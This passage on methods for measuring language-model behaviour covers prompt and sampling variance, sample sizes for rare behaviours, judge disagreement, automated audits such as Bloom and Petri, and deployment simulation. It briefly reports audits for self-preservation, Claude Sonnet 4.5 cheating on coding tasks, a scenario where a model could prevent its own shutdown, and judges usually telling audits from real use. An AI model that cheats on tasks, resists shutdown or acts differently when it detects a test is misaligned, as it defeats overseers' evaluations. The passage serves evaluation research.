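This calculation requires running each prompt more than once. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the wording and layout of standard test questions and found that a single kind of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. They ran each prompt only once, so they describe their estimate of variation due to prompts as an upper limit that may include sampling noise.

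*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates random noise in a model's expressed values from the effect of prompt wording. It measures noise by running one prompt with ten random seeds, and the effect of wording by running 30 versions of the prompt at a temperature of zero. If a model gives fewer than two valid answers, the method leaves its noise undefined, so that constant refusal doesn't count as perfect stability. However, a temperature of zero can make a tiny effect of wording look like a complete reversal. If a new wording lowers the probability of an answer from 51% to 49%, the model may go from always giving that answer to never giving it.

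A few replies to a prompt may show what a model usually does, but estimating how often it does something requires many more. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three replies matched it 95% of the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates how often a prompt leads to an unsafe reply, and its estimates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt.

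### How much prompts matter depends on the trait

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) measures how much prompts, models and repeats each contribute to variation in replies. The researchers asked 12 models for original uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 replies per prompt. The prompts included a plain request, one with a worked example, one that gave the model a creative persona, and one with spelling errors. The researchers used software to score the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5 and counted the ideas in each reply, a measure they call fluency.

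| Source of variation | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeats of the same prompt | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The combination figure for fluency is what remains after subtracting the other three from 100%.

These shares can help a tester decide between more prompts and more repeats, by the same method as Hung's generalisability coefficient. For one model's average over p prompts with r replies each,

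error = (prompt + combination) / p + repeats / (p × r)

| Design | Error, originality | Error, fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 reply | 59.1 | 48.8 |
| 1 prompt, 10 replies | 49.6 | 18.4 |
| 10 prompts, 1 reply each | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| 10 prompts, 10 replies each | 5.0 | 1.8 |

The errors are percentages of the total variance in the study. With a single prompt, going from one reply to ten reduces the error by 62% for fluency but only 16% for originality. Spreading the ten replies over ten prompts reduces the error much more for both traits. But with one reply per prompt, the tester can't tell whether a difference between two prompts is noise.

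The shares also depend on the choice of prompts. The persona prompt, a prompt to think across different fields and a prompt to avoid generic ideas all increased originality. Minor changes, such as rewording and spelling errors, had little effect on originality, so a study of only minor changes would have attributed much less variation to prompts. No prompt asked for more or fewer ideas, though a request for exactly five would presumably have a large effect on fluency.

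Haase and colleagues give a narrow 95% interval of 35.82–37.14% for the effect of prompts on originality. They calculated it by resampling replies to the same ten prompts, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing those ten.

A feature that seems superficial can affect content. One prompt included an instruction not to use titles or colons. The models followed it almost perfectly, but they also listed fewer ideas and repeated the same ones more often, which lowered the share of unique ideas by 5.9 percentage points compared with the plain request.

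Some models also take more prompts to describe than others. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second for originality under every prompt, while Grok 4.1 ranked first under the persona prompt and as low as eleventh under others. Any one of the ten prompts would have been enough to rank Gemini roughly correctly, but a tester can't know in advance how much a model's rank will vary between prompts.

Romanou and colleagues found similar differences in accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

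| Model | Typing errors and other word changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A tester who used only paraphrases would have concluded that Llama is the most robust of the four models. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its usual performance may be more stable.

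Romanou and colleagues found that prompts accounted for up to half of the variation in a model's correct and incorrect answers. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, they accounted for only 2.7%. The two studies used different prompts and measured different things. Romanou and colleagues counted every question on which rewording the prompt changed whether the answer was correct. Messing measured uncertainty in the overall score, where an answer that becomes correct can cancel out one that becomes incorrect.

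### How a sample can miss a signature

Suppose a word occurs in 20% of a model's replies under a condition that makes up 5% of use, and never occurs elsewhere. Its overall rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. If a tester samples 100 replies from ordinary use, the chance of missing the word is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester would need 299 replies from ordinary use, but only 14 from that condition.

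Dividing the sample evenly between conditions doesn't always help much. With 20 equally common conditions and five replies from each, the chance of missing the word is 0.8^5, or 33%. Sampling a condition directly helps much more when the condition is rare. If the condition made up only 0.5% of use, a tester would need about 3,000 replies from ordinary use, but only 14 from the condition itself. However, the tester has to know that the condition exists to sample it deliberately.

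Suppose the tester collects 30 replies under another condition and the word never appears. The upper 95% limit on the word's rate under that condition is the value of p for which (1 − p)^30 = 0.05, or about 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of replies gives a quick approximation, in this case 10%. The limit applies only to the condition sampled, so the word could still occur in 20% of replies under a different one. Thirty replies to different questions give better evidence about a condition than 30 replies to one question.

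Haase and colleagues recommend sampling at least 50 replies to estimate how often a model produces exceptional ideas, which they define as the most original 1% of all replies. For many models, 50 is too few, because a kind of reply that a model gives 1% of the time would be missing from about 61% of samples that size.

### Averages, worst cases and scoring

Some users see the favourite word at a rate of 20% under the affected condition. Its average rate is 1% over ordinary use, or 10% if a tester gives equal weight to the affected condition and one other, so neither average shows the higher rate.

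Reporting the worst condition avoids this problem but is more sensitive to noise. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of replies under each of 20 conditions, and a tester collects 30 replies per condition. There is about a 71% chance that at least one condition will have four or more bad replies, a measured rate of 13% or higher. The tester should therefore collect new replies under the apparent worst condition before reporting its rate.

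To study style, a tester can compare the distributions of a model's replies under different prompt conditions. *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison* (Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) plots how often a model makes particular choices of content, expression and structure under each condition. The plots show patterns that are hard to see in single replies or overall scores.

Scoring can also create an apparent difference between conditions. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies arose because rigid scoring rules rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. They tested Gemma-2 on a set of science questions with 12 prompt templates. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the templates was 28 percentage points when they scored the probabilities of the answer options, but 0.5 points when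 another language model judged its written answers.

This is a serious objection to the largest effects in the early studies. Mizrahi and colleagues, for example, required an exact match with the expected answer in many of their tests. But individual answers can vary even when the average is stable. When Hua and colleagues had people check answers from six tests, whether the answer was correct depended on the template for 27% of the questions.

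Using a language model as the judge adds another condition to vary. Messing had three models judge the safety of the same 141 replies. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, while the wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5% by itself and 12.4% in combination with the judge. By contrast, replacing the judge barely changed Hua and colleagues' results on the science questions, which have known correct answers. Judgments of flattery have no such answers to check against, so judges will probably disagree more about them, which is a good reason to use several.

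### Automated audits

Writing hundreds of scenarios by hand is slow, so some testers now have language models write them. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic that does this. The tester describes a behaviour, and a language model invents scenarios that might bring it out. A model then plays the user and simulates any software tools, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation, with three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour.

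To compare repeats with new conditions, researchers ran 50 scenarios five times each, then wrote five variants of each of ten scenarios. In both cases, scores varied little when a scenario's average was very high or very low, and a lot in between. This pattern is partly automatic, because an average can be close to 1 or 10 only if nearly all the scores are. The similar pattern for repeats and variants suggests that much of the difference between variants may be noise.

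The results depend on which model runs the conversations. In one check, the researchers secretly instructed a model to become increasingly peppy. When GPT-5 played the user, the instructed model scored only about 1 point higher for this behaviour than a model without the instruction, compared with about 6 points higher when other models played the user. An automated audit can cover many more conditions than a person could write, but those conditions are the ones that the model running the audit tends to invent. Gupta and colleagues therefore advise testers to publish the full configuration with every result.

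Invented scenarios may also not resemble real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied this problem with Petri, another Anthropic tool, which explores a model's behaviour more broadly. They showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to identify the audit. The judge mistook the audit for real use in only 4.6% of pairs. Giving Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised this to 32.8%. A judge that couldn't tell the transcripts apart would be wrong in 50% of pairs.

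The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tasks. This suggests that artificial details don't always distort the result. However, the judge could still identify most of the audits, and the main experiment covered only one kind of misconduct. Realistic details also helped little when the scenario was implausible, such as one where the model could prevent its own shutdown.

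### Sampling from real conversations

Before releasing a model, OpenAI uses it to replay past conversations, a method called deployment simulation. This avoids invented conditions and samples real ones roughly in proportion to their use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a test with GPT-5.4 on kinds of misconduct whose rates in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 92% of cases, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts.

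Challenging prompts are still useful because a sample of ordinary use can miss a rare condition that leads to serious harm. A prompt that nobody has tried may also matter if someone claims that a model never behaves in a certain way. OpenAI uses simulation alongside targeted tests partly because the two methods give different information about a model.

Replaying conversations works least well for agents that use software tools, because their behaviour depends on files and network services that are hard to recreate. If the replayed text includes an older model's replies, the new model may imitate their style, as the models in Tian's experiments did. Users may also ask a new model for different things, so past conversations may not represent its future use.

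Outside testers rarely have access to private conversations. OpenAI has examined whether WildChat, a public collection of real chat logs, could substitute for them. Testers who use such a collection need to check that it includes the personalities, tools and kinds of request that their claim covers.
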